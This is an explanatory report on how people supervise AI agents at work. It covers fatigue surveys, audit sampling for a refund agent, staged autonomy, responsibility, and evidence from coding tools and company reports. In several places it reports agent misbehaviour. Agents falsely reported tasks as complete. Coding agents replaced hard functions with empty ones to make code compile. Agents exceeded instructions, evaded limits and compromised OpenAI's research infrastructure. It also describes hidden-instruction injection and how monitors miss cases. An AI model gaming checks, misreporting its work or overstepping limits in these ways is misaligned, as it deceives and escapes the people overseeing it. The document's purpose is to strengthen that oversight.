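The best-known figures on strain also come from a consultancy. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) reports a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) survey of 1,488 full-time US workers. It defines "brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing more AI than a person can cope with. People described a buzzing feeling, mental fog and headaches.

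The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits* reports that 14% of the AI users surveyed said they had experienced brain fry. Workers whose jobs required a lot of AI oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more fatigue and 19% more information overload. Those with brain fry reported 39% more major errors, and 34% of them intended to quit, compared with 25% of the others. The rate of brain fry ranged from 6% in legal work to 26% in marketing. It was 18% among software engineers, according to ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*.

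In BCG's survey, people felt more productive with two AI tools than with one, and most productive with three. Reported productivity fell beyond four. The survey counted tools rather than agents, so it doesn't show that people can supervise only three agents. One coding tool can run ten agents, and three tools may all be chatbots that take no actions. How productive people felt may also differ from how much they got done.

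The answers are all self-reported, and BCG sells advice on AI projects. A survey also can't show that oversight caused the strain. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that early adopters were most at risk, and a BCG partner says the researchers had seen the problem in people regarded as high performers. Such people may already have had heavier workloads. The survey is better evidence that many supervisors feel overloaded than that they can supervise any particular number of agents.

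People who used AI to replace repetitive tasks, however, had burnout scores 15% lower. This is consistent with handing work over being less of a strain than having to watch it, though the same doubts about self-reports apply.

The controlled experiments with vehicles avoid some of these problems, but they were short. Cummings and Mitchell's missions lasted 30 minutes each, and the same load may be too much for an eight-hour day. BCG's researchers recommend limiting how many agents a person uses at once. A limit is sensible even on weak evidence, but each organisation should set the number from its own measurements.

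### Measuring NT and IT over a week

A supervisor can do this with a notebook or a spreadsheet. She should start with perhaps three agents doing real work under the usual safeguards.

1. Whenever an agent needs help, she writes down when the trouble began, when she turned to it and when the agent was working properly again. The agent's log should show when the trouble began.
2. She counts the time it takes to find her place as part of the intervention. If she steps in and finds nothing wrong, she records the time but doesn't count it as a problem.
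3. Each day, she checks an audit sample of finished work. Any fault she finds goes on the list, with the time from when it began to when she found it. She notes the checking time separately.
4. At ten random moments a day, she counts how many agents are doing useful work.

At the end of the week, she divides three totals by the number of problems. The time the agents worked well gives NT, the time she spent intervening gives IT, and the time that problems went unnoticed or waited for her gives WT. For example, if the agents did 42 hours of good work and had 70 problems, NT is 36 minutes. If she spent seven hours intervening, IT is 6 minutes, and the simple formula gives a fan-out of 7. If the problems waited a total of 350 minutes, WT is 5 minutes and the revised fan-out is 4.3. She should plan for four agents, or fewer if checking takes up much of her day.

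A supervisor shouldn't estimate neglect time (NT) by leaving an agent alone to see how long it works without help. Olsen and Wood tried this with their robots and consistently got figures that were too high. Real users stepped in early when they expected a problem, and they set shorter goals because they didn't trust the robots.

Seventy problems are enough for a rough answer, though NT could easily be off by a quarter. She can check it against the random counts. If she has four agents and finds an average of only two at work, the others are waiting for her or going wrong, and she should remove one. If nearly all of them are working and she is busy less than 70% of the time, including checking, she can add one and compare the number of correct tasks she gets each day before and after. She needs to measure again if the model or the kind of work changes.

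## Letting agents run without live supervision

When nobody supervises an agent while it runs, fan-out no longer limits how many agents an organisation can use. The supervisor works before and after the run instead. According to *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), once people stop supervising an agent's steps, its failures come more often from design or specification errors than from mistakes in carrying out the task. A badly written limit also affects every action it covers until somebody checks the results.

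Suppose an online shop gets about 100 requests a day for refunds of up to £30, averaging £20. Its agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order and grants the refund. The agent is a reasonable candidate for running alone, because each mistake costs little and the shop can quickly build up a record of how it performs. However, IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that should need a person's approval, so the shop would need good limits and good evidence to depart from that advice.

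### Limits set in advance

The agent should have only the tools and data it needs. It needs to read orders and refund the card used for payment, but not to browse the web or change a customer's bank details. The payment software should enforce the £30 limit. IMDA adds that people shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves, so a clerk who can refund only £20 can't let the agent refund £30.

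A ceiling on each refund doesn't limit the total, because a faulty agent could pay out £30 a thousand times. If the shop also caps refunds at £2,500 a day and somebody checks the accounts every Monday, the agent can pay out at most £17,500 between checks. An hourly limit would further slow the losses from a sudden fault and give an alarm time to reach someone.

The shop can also let the agent grant refunds but not refuse them, so that any claim it would refuse goes to a member of staff. No customer then loses out through a refusal that nobody reviewed. The agent could still refund an item that was never returned, or pay £12 to a customer who is owed £21.

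Staff need a way to undo refunds, and they should test it before relying on it. If the shop pays all refunds in one nightly batch, staff can cancel a wrong one until the batch is sent. Once the bank has paid, the shop can only ask for the money back. The test should confirm that cancelling a refund also corrects the ledger and stops the email telling the customer to expect the money.

The agent also needs a named owner, here the head of customer service, who can change its limits and switch it off.

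Baum and colleagues argue that prohibitions alone are not enough. In what they call anticipatory oversight, the person responsible writes a "normative agenda" before the agent starts and revises it after inspecting what the agent did. It has four kinds of content:

- Purposes, such as settling honest claims quickly.
- Boundaries, such as the £30 ceiling.
- Considerations for cases that the rules don't settle, such as giving the benefit of the doubt to a customer whose last parcel went missing.
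- Escalation triggers, such as handing over any claim that mentions an injury.

The triggers can bring a person back in during the run.

### Checks after the run

The log should record what the agent did and on what grounds: the customer's message, the records the agent opened, the rule it applied, the amount, and the versions of the model and the limits in force. Staff can later use the version numbers to find every refund granted under a faulty version. The payment system should write the payment entries, because an agent's own account may be wrong. Baum and colleagues cite tests by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported tasks as complete when the underlying system showed that they weren't.

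An auditor who checks refunds one at a time can miss a harmful pattern. Baum and colleagues describe an agent that runs a research leader's correspondence. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week it disproportionately declines students asking for supervision. Similarly, the refund agent might pass claims written in poor English to staff more often than others, so those customers wait days longer, though each handover would look like sensible caution. To find the pattern, the shop would have to compare waiting times across groups of customers.

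Customers need a way to complain to a person who can overturn the agent's decision. Complaints will come from people who received too little, but hardly anyone complains about a refund they weren't owed, so a low number of complaints is poor evidence that the agent is accurate.

The shop should also have a written plan for incidents, covering who stops the agent, how staff find the affected customers, who tells them, and how the shop handles claims in the meantime.

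### What a clean audit sample shows

A shop can audit a random sample of its agent's work to estimate how often the agent makes mistakes. Teachers can do the same with machine-marked essays by re-scoring a random selection.

If a fraction p of refunds are faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen refunds are all sound is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For small p, this falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if n randomly chosen refunds contain no fault, the shop can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 3/n. That limit is 1% for 300 clean refunds and 0.1% for 3,000. An agent with a fault rate of 1% or more would get 300 refunds in a row right less than 5% of the time. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and drug researchers use it when a trial finds no case of a particular side effect. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes about 4.6.

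If the sample does contain a fault, the shop needs a larger one to support the same claim:

| Faults found | Upper limit from 300 refunds | Sample needed for "under 1%" | Sample needed for "under 0.1%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 630 | 6,300 |

The shop has to choose the sample size and the number of faults it will accept before it starts. If it keeps adding refunds until the result looks good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds. Requiring a sample with no faults can also keep a good agent from passing. An agent with a true fault rate of 0.2% has only a 55% chance of handling 300 refunds without a fault, but a 75% chance of making at most one fault in 475 refunds.

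These figures depend on the refunds being chosen at random, the checks being reliable and conditions staying the same. Software should pick the refunds to check, because an auditor in a hurry may choose the short, simple ones.

The auditor's checks have to catch the faults that exist. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a study that found no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked and how long they followed the patients. Both questions apply to refunds. If the auditor catches only 60% of faults, 300 clean refunds support the claim that under 1.7% of refunds are faulty, and she would need 500 to support a claim of under 1%. If she checks a refund the next morning, she may miss a fault that emerges only when the real cardholder objects three weeks later.

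The result applies to future refunds only if conditions stay the same. A new model version may make different mistakes, so the old version's 300 clean refunds are not evidence about it. A change in the mix of claims can matter just as much. Suppose 30 of the 300 refunds were in foreign currencies. The rule of three applies to subgroups too, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials, so 30 clean cases support only a fault rate under 10% for foreign refunds, and the true rate could be 9%. If it were, and the shop expanded abroad until half its refunds were in foreign currencies, those refunds alone would push the overall fault rate to 4.5%.

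An agent's good record can stop predicting its fault rate once someone tries to exploit it. Random sampling measures how often faults occur in ordinary claims, but a fraudster searches for a fault she can exploit and then repeats it. If she finds wording that always gets a refund and posts it online, the fault rate could rise from 0.2% to 20% in a day.

### Faults too rare for a sample

Suppose one refund request in 100,000 contains hidden instructions that make the agent reveal another customer's address. Even a random sample of 3,000 requests would have a 97% chance of including none of these. *Normal-Tissue Absence, Rather Than Cross-Patient Prevalence, Limits a Fixed Splice-Junction Panel*, a study of possible markers for liver cancer, makes the same point about searching healthy tissue for rare genetic material, where the expected result is to find none whether or not it occurs there.

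The shop therefore also needs targeted checks, which look for a particular fault where it is most likely to occur. Staff could read every request from an account whose email address changed that week, and any second claim a customer makes within a month. They could compare the day's refunds with the bank's total. They could also send messages containing hidden instructions to a test copy of the agent, since it would take years for enough real ones to arrive.

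The auditor should keep the results of these targeted checks separate from the random sample, because suspicious claims contain more faults than ordinary ones and would make the agent look worse than it is. Targeted checks also find only the kinds of fault that somebody has thought of, so the limits on data and spending have to contain the damage from the rest. If a single fault would be intolerable, the action should still require approval, however good the agent's record is.

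### Moving towards less supervision, and back

An organisation can release an agent in stages, widening who uses it and what it can access. Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*, a law firm's summary of Singapore's framework, describes how GovTech, which builds the government's digital services, introduced coding agents. GovTech first limited them to its own employees and to low-risk systems, with no external tools, while it set up central logging and tested its safeguards against attacks. Utah is also using stages to release an AI system that renews prescriptions.

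The shop can do the same with supervision, moving refunds from approval to watching and then to no live supervision. It should judge each kind of action separately. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) warns against using a single trust score. Its example is a trading agent that might be trusted to buy small amounts of a few easily sold shares but not to borrow money or transfer funds.

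Published schemes differ on the evidence they require. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI, recommends three, five and eight work cycles at successive levels, with a low error rate and no critical errors. Counting cycles is a weak test on its own, because three cycles of ten actions each, even with no errors, would support only the claim that the error rate is under 10%.

Weber and Taneja's *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) bases an agent's promotion partly on how often people correct it. This correction rate must be below a set threshold and lower than it was three review periods earlier, and a person must authorise the promotion. Taken literally, this rule would never promote an agent that needed no corrections from the start, because its rate can't fall. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that corrections also fall when the reviewer stops checking, and they recommend planting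 known errors to detect this. Their small pilot measured the quality of an agent's answers, as scored by another AI model, so it didn't test whether the promotion rules work.

For the refund agent, an audit sample is better evidence than the correction rate. The auditor should judge the agent's proposals as they were before the clerk changed anything. Otherwise she will be measuring the agent and the clerk together.

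| Structure | What happens to a refund | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A clerk approves each one | At most one fault in 475 random proposals, spread over four weeks |
| Watching | It waits two hours, and a clerk can cancel it | The same result from 475 new cases, a successful drill, and no successful attack on a test copy |
| No live supervision | It leaves in the nightly batch | An audit of 60 random refunds a week to stay at this level |

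In this case, evidence that the agent's fault rate is under 1% is strong enough to let it issue refunds without a clerk's approval. If each approval takes £1 of a clerk's time, approving 100 refunds a day costs £100. At a 1% fault rate, the agent makes about one wrong refund a day, which loses £20.

The head of customer service can propose a move to less supervision, but the finance director should authorise it in writing after reading the audit results, because the head of customer service would benefit from the saved staff time. Returning to more supervision should be much easier. In *HAIF*, any team member can trigger the return without approval. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) requires a person's authorisation for each step towards more autonomy, but none for a step towards less.

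The shop should write down the triggers for a return in advance:

- One serious fault, such as revealing a customer's address, sends refunds straight back to approval.
- Two ordinary faults in a week's audit send them back to watching.
- A new model version, tool or type of product sends the refunds it affects back to approval, and their record starts again.
- If the agent reaches the daily cap, it stops until somebody has looked at the day's refunds.
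- If nobody has time to do the weekly audit, refunds go back to approval or stop.

If the fault rate rose to 5%, a week's audit would have an 81% chance of finding two or more faults. At a rate of 0.5%, the rule would return refunds to live supervision unnecessarily in about 4% of weeks, or twice a year. That is acceptable for a rule that nobody has to argue about. Keeping refunds under live supervision for at least four weeks after each return would stop them from switching back and forth.

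A change of model is easy to overlook, especially if a supplier makes it. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the May edition recommends change management to keep small modifications from growing into larger problems. In *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, software moves an agent down a level if an upgrade pushes an error measure past its threshold. The shop can screen a new version by running it on already audited claims, but should still collect a fresh sample.

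A return to approval works only if staff have the time and skill to approve claims. Approving 100 claims a day at two and a half minutes each takes more than four hours. The clerks may also be out of practice by then, a risk that Mitchell and colleagues describe, so they should settle a few claims by hand every week. *Making Agents More Consistent* concedes that an organisation is taking a gamble when it moves people from catching errors to authorising changes.

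### Who answers when nobody was watching?

Suppose the refund agent falls for a trick that nobody foresaw and sends a customer's home address to her former partner, and no employee saw the message before it was sent. On a common view in philosophy, a person is morally responsible for a harm only if she had some control over it and could have known about it. Nobody at the shop seems to meet either condition. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and it is a serious objection to unsupervised agents, because an organisation could avoid responsibility by making sure nobody was watching.

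Baum and colleagues reply that the person who set the limits is responsible. Her role gave her a duty to guard against this kind of harm, which she carried out by writing and revising the agenda and inspecting the results. She therefore owes the customer an answer even if she did everything her role required. They call this strict moral answerability, borrowing "strict" from offences for which the law requires no proof of intent or negligence.

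The head of customer service can owe the customer an answer without deserving blame. She might justify what happened by showing that the limits were adequate, or offer an excuse by admitting that the limits should have covered the case but showing that she couldn't reasonably have known. If she can do neither, she may deserve blame. The customer is entitled to an answer even if the logs don't show why the agent sent the address.

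The philosopher David Shoemaker objects to this kind of view. He argues that people can't be answerable for something unless they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it, and that they have no such opportunity when a harm is unforeseeable. Maximilian Kiener, one of Baum's co-authors, answers that an earlier opportunity is enough. Although the head of customer service couldn't have stopped that message, she could have denied the agent access to home addresses beforehand.

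Kiener's answer is convincing. The shop chose to let the agent run alone and had plenty of time to consider what the agent could reach. Someone who lets a dog off the lead has to answer for what it does, even if she wasn't watching. The supplier may have to answer as well, for example if the agent ignored a clear limit. Baum and colleagues stress that this doesn't reduce the shop's responsibility, since both can be fully answerable for the same harm.

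However, an explanation doesn't cover the customer's moving costs, and Baum and colleagues leave open who must compensate her. If nobody was at fault, nobody deserves blame, so their account doesn't close the gap for readers who think of it as a lack of anyone to blame.

The account also covers only a single person who supervises her own agents. It leaves out institutions and shared supervision, though most workplaces involve both. In the shop, the finance director authorised the agent to run alone, senior managers decided how many clerks to keep, and a supplier built the model. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that an employer's rules may shape what the supervisor can write. Holding her responsible for everything would then invite the kind of scapegoating that Green describes among reviewers. The shop can reduce this risk by recording who set each limit and giving the owner the power to refuse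 to run the agent.

Baum and colleagues also warn that written agendas and inspection records can create an illusion of control. On their account, an agenda controls an agent only if changing the agenda changes what the agent does. The shop could check this on a test copy by lowering the ceiling to £20 and seeing whether the agent still grants £25. It could then remove the instruction about customers whose parcels went missing and see whether the agent treats those customers differently.

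Baum and colleagues require that the agenda can express reasons and exceptions as well as flat rules, that a person can compare the agent's record with it, and that revisions take effect quickly and reliably. They conclude that current agents don't appear to meet these requirements in any demanding sense, and that organisations should postpone high-risk uses until they do. The refund agent is low-risk, and ordinary software can enforce its most important limits. The correspondence agent, their main example, has to weigh a student's needs against a journalist's deadline, which a payment ceiling or access rule can't do for it. Their account therefore supports running the refund agent unsupervised better than it supports doing the same with the correspondence agent.

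## Software, office and customer-service agents

Most of the evidence about agents at work comes from software engineering, because programmers were the first to use them heavily. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines about a million actions by agents running on the company's models. Nearly half were in software engineering, while customer service, sales, finance and online retail each made up no more than a few per cent.

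Surveys suggest that most programmers now use AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites one in which over 70% of developers used it every day, and another that put adoption at 90%. Some employers insist on it. Shopify calls effective use of AI a "fundamental expectation" of its staff, and Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt the tools.

Surveys are a weaker guide to supervision than records of what people do. A survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues, which Anthropic cites, found that the agents firms had deployed tended to be simple and supervised by people. But in *Let the Agent Do It?*, two in five software practitioners said they let agents run with little monitoring. Both findings could be true, since a firm may build a cautious product for its customers while its own programmers work with fewer checks.

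### Permission settings in coding tools

A coding agent edits files, runs commands and sometimes publishes code. Its permission settings determine which of these actions need approval, so an engineer can switch supervision structures by changing a setting. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes four settings in the company's coding agent.

| Setting | What happens | Structure by the do-nothing test |
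|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | The agent asks before it edits a file or runs a command | In the loop |
| Sandbox | The agent works freely in an isolated area | On the loop if the engineer watches, otherwise out |
| Auto mode | A separate AI model checks the riskier actions and blocks some of them | On the loop if the engineer watches, otherwise out |
| Permission checks off | The agent does whatever its tools allow | On the loop if the engineer watches, otherwise out |

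Auto mode checks each risky action before it happens, but it is not human-in-the-loop supervision because the agent keeps working when the engineer is away.

In auto mode, the agent can read and search files, and it can edit files inside the project because version control keeps the old copies. The checking model reviews everything else, such as running commands or fetching web pages. It receives the user's messages and the action itself but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway it toward a bad decision.

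When the checking model blocks an action, the agent has to look for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person has to look at it. If the agent has no way to ask anyone, the software ends the session.

In Anthropic's test on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, the check blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. At that rate, ten agents taking a combined 300 actions an hour would have about one harmless action blocked each hour, and the blocked agent could usually find another way without calling its supervisor.

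The check did worse on 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, missing 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated a loosely worded request as permission. An engineer who asks an agent to "clean up" a set of changes, for instance, hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the changes' history.

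Anthropic says auto mode can't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, but careful review is rare. Users accepted 93% of manual prompts, and most testers in a later Anthropic experiment let a dangerous command through. All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the tool.

When a user switches to auto mode, Claude Code drops some earlier approvals, including blanket permission to run shell commands. Otherwise, the commands that could do the most damage would bypass the checking model.

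### How supervision changes with experience

Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

People with about ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9%. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

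This looks like a move from in-the-loop to on-the-loop supervision, and the company takes the interruptions as a sign that people are actively watching. Other explanations are possible. Claude Code's default settings at the time made new users approve each action, which already gave them regular chances to correct the agent. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction.

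Many interruptions have little to do with catching errors. Users made about 32% of them to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, and 17% because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users stopped it because they had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. If the 32% applies equally to experienced users, they correct the agent or add information about once every 35 turns. The data don't show how many errors users missed.

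The agent also stops by itself to ask questions. It did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 11% of stops were to get approval. These stops work even when the supervisor isn't paying attention, but they don't help when the agent is confident and wrong.

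Few turns are long, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then got somewhat shorter. Among the company's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. An AI model classified which tasks had succeeded, so the success rate is less certain than the counts of interruptions.

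Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action an agent takes. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but independent research on approval fatigue supports it. Anthropic's data can't show that people catch enough errors when they monitor agents instead of approving each action.

### One engineer and a million lines of code

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used agents to convert Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) says he ported 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used one of its unreleased models, so this is a company's account of its own product.

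He spent about three hours working out translation rules with the agent before it wrote any code. He then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. Over the 11 days he ran about 50 workflows. In most of them, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing agents saw the changes but none of the first agent's reasoning. At the peak, four workflows ran at once with 16 agents each.

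Sumner spent most of those days reading the output and looking for problems. When he found one, he usually changed the workflow's instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. About two minutes into the full run, for example, agents sharing a copy of the code began disrupting each other's work, so he banned the commands responsible. Later, agents that were supposed to make the code compile replaced some difficult functions with empty ones. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds, so he told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

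He can't have read all the new code. The finished change added just over a million lines, so even reading 12 hours a day, he would have had to get through 127 lines a minute. He read a good deal of the new code beside the old and checked whether the reviewing agents were catching the differences.

He was therefore on the loop for the workflows, out of the loop for most individual edits, and in the loop for the final decision to merge the new code into Bun. Before merging, he waited until every test passed on all six platforms, confirmed that the tests had run, and tried the program himself.

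Sixty-four agents is far more than the fan-out of any robot operator in the earlier experiments, but Sumner supervised them as workflows, up to four at once, rather than individually. Tests and other agents found most of the faults, and one change to the instructions could correct every agent in a workflow.

The port is known to have broken 19 things that had worked before, and Sumner says the team has fixed them all. Most of these failures came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line that checked for errors also did necessary work. Rust leaves such checks out of the version that users receive, so the released program skipped that work. The reviewing agents all ran on the same family of models as the agents that wrote the code, so they may have been prone to missing some of the same mistakes.

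Sumner reports that Claude Code has run on the new version of Bun since 17 June and that hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) inspected his own copy of Claude Code and found a Bun version number newer than any official release. This supports the claim that the new code is in use, but it isn't evidence of the code's quality.

The agents' work would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year to do the same job by hand. But the job suited agents unusually well, because he had a complete original to copy and over a million automatic checks that worked in either language. The bookkeeper has no comparable way to check whether a reminder is tactful.

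### When human review can't keep up

Software teams usually add code through pull requests, sets of changes that a colleague reviews before they join the shared code. If the changes need that colleague's approval to go in, she is in the loop for the finished product.

The best independent evidence on how agents affect this checkpoint comes from a single company. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software firm told engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. A study by He and colleagues covers the records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

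By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
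| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automated review | 19% | 84% |

The drop from 89% to 68% understates the growth in unreviewed code. Of every 100 pull requests at the start, 11 had no human review. By the end, there were 310 pull requests for every original 100, and about 99 of them had no human review, nine times as many. Reviews with written comments also rose, from 39 to about 65 on the same scale, so reviewers weren't doing less work, but the amount of code grew much faster.

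Late in the period, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, with no human in the loop. The target may have made this more tempting, because it counted merged pull requests and gave no credit for careful review.

The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed about the same or fell slightly. Engineers were also no more likely to follow their AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that these measures miss many defects, failures in service and maintenance problems. Engineers undo a change only if somebody notices a fault, and fewer people were reviewing the changes, so the stable figures are weak evidence that the missing reviews did no harm.

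They recommend that companies set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output. Companies should also decide in advance which changes can go in without human review. Otherwise, people may skip reviews just because the queue is long.

Evidence from public code is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the review rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so it may have more to do with who uses AI than with how reviewers treat the code.

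Review was much rarer for "fleet operators", a group whose work shows heavy automation. Their review rate fell below 30%. It was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI-written pull requests, so agents can't explain all of the difference from other contributors.

### Longer tasks and a pause at OpenAI

Agents still need help with long tasks, even at the companies that build them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person 4–8 hours. The figure leaves out failed tasks, some of which might have succeeded if someone had stepped in.

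By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. That would average about three agents per person if the agents ran only during working hours. Some people run many more. The median researcher used over $600 of computing a day, while the top 10% used over $7,000.

Approving actions one at a time works poorly for such long tasks. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model took unwanted actions that the company's tests hadn't predicted. Sometimes each step looked acceptable, but the sequence led to a result that nobody would have approved.

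OpenAI withdrew access to the model. It used the incidents to write new tests, trained the model to keep following instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions. If the monitor finds signs that the model is evading a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI then restored limited access. By the do-nothing test, the user is on the loop while the session runs and in the loop once the monitor has paused it.

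When OpenAI replayed a small set of past incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the missed ones to be minor. It also reported no serious evasion in the several weeks since access returned. However, it gave no detection rate, and several weeks of limited use is a short test. OpenAI made the first version of the monitor deliberately cautious and has since been adjusting it to interrupt people less.

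On 20 July, the day it published this account, OpenAI shut down a service it used to train models because it had discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company says it restored the service with more restrictions and extended its monitoring. Safeguards for one internal model had not been enough to protect OpenAI's other systems.

Restricting one model can also move the work to others. In August, OpenAI imposed extra security rules on its Astra model. The following week, researchers gave Astra-class models 59.2% less computing power for one kind of training, but gave other models enough extra to offset about 85% of that fall. A manager who pauses one agent should check whether her staff have started using another.

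### Customer service and back-office work

The evidence on office agents is much thinner, and most of it describes what agents are set up to do. Anthropic had an AI model rate the actions in its sample from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. The average ratings for some office and financial tasks were:

| Task | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Watching email and alerting staff to urgent messages | 7.5 | 1.7 |
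| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |

Agents that sorted customer-service requests also scored above 6 for autonomy. Sorting is a sensible task to hand over because an employee who opens a misplaced complaint can pass it to the right team. No employee does a similar check after an agent answers a complaint.

The risk rating for cryptocurrency looks too low for anyone trading real money, though Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real or simulated.

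Anthropic also estimates that 73% of the actions in its sample had a human in the loop "in some way", which is a much looser standard than approval of each action. The company treats this figure as an upper limit because the AI model sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones.

About 8,000 of the actions in the sample, or 0.8%, seemed irreversible. The company's example is sending an email to a customer. The share is probably far higher in customer service, where writing to customers is most of the job. Because the sample consists largely of programming, its average is a poor guide to how closely a firm should supervise an agent that answers complaints.

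In the back-office case studies from Singapore's framework, Dayos, Terminal 3 and PwC Singapore all have people supervise most closely the steps where mistakes would be hardest to correct. But the firms chose to describe these designs, and none gives a measured error rate, so the case studies show how to arrange supervision but not how well it works. The law firm Rajah & Tann, whose head of technology contributed to the framework's update, says the case studies are meant as examples for other organisations to follow. Baker McKenzie adds that the update incorporates feedback from industry.

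None of these firms gives a measured escalation rate. The closest figure is Dayos's 40%, which is the share of IT requests that its rules send to staff. Even a measured rate could mislead, because if only 5% of customers reach a human, the agent may have solved everyone else's problem, or the others may have given up. A firm should also count how many people come back with the same complaint.

### Security work

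Security teams often get more alarms than they can investigate, but Bun's developers have set up their testing so that very few reach them. Since the port, they have run a fuzzer, a program that feeds unusual input to software to make it fail, on the parts of Bun that read files and code. The fuzzer sends each bug it finds to an agent, which reproduces it and proposes a fix in a pull request. A person reviews each pull request, so the team is in the loop for every fix.

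According to Sumner, the fuzzer had run the code 100 billion times by early July, which led to about 15 pull requests. The port was at most eight weeks old by then, so that is roughly two a week. Reviewers can give each one proper attention, unlike the reviewers in He and colleagues' study, whose workload doubled. They can also run the failing example before and after the fix, which gives them good evidence of whether it works.

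Intrusion alerts are harder to judge than crashes, which are clearly faults, because a login from another country may be an attacker or an employee on holiday. An agent that dismisses such alerts could hide a real attack, and its low number of escalations would look like success. An analyst who relies on it should audit a sample of the alerts it dismisses. Sumner's figures don't include how many bugs the fuzzer missed or how many of the agent's fixes people rejected.

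### Which structure each kind of work uses

| Work | Structure in use | Main reason | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Moving from in to on the loop | Edits are easy to undo, and there are too many prompts | Anthropic |
| Merging code | In the loop, but software increasingly replaces the reviewer | Agents produce code faster than people can review it | He and colleagues, independently |
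| Large ports | On the loop, with human approval at the end | Tests check most of the details | Sumner, who works for Anthropic |
| Long research tasks | On the loop, with alarms for suspicious sequences | Harm can build up over many steps | OpenAI |
| Sorting and reminders | Often little human direction | Mistakes usually cost little | Anthropic |
| Payroll and IT changes | Limits or approval, depending on the step | Some mistakes are hard to reverse | Firms in Singapore's framework |
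| Fixing security bugs | In the loop | There are few fixes, and people can test them | Sumner |

Customer service doesn't seem to have settled on a way to supervise AI agents. Sorting requests needs little supervision, but whether to let an agent reply or pay compensation depends on how much each mistake would harm the customer.

The companies' reports mostly describe agents doing more work with fewer interruptions. The independent study of a company under pressure to produce more code found that human review became less common and less thorough. These findings are compatible, because an agent can become more useful while the people responsible for it check a smaller share of its work.

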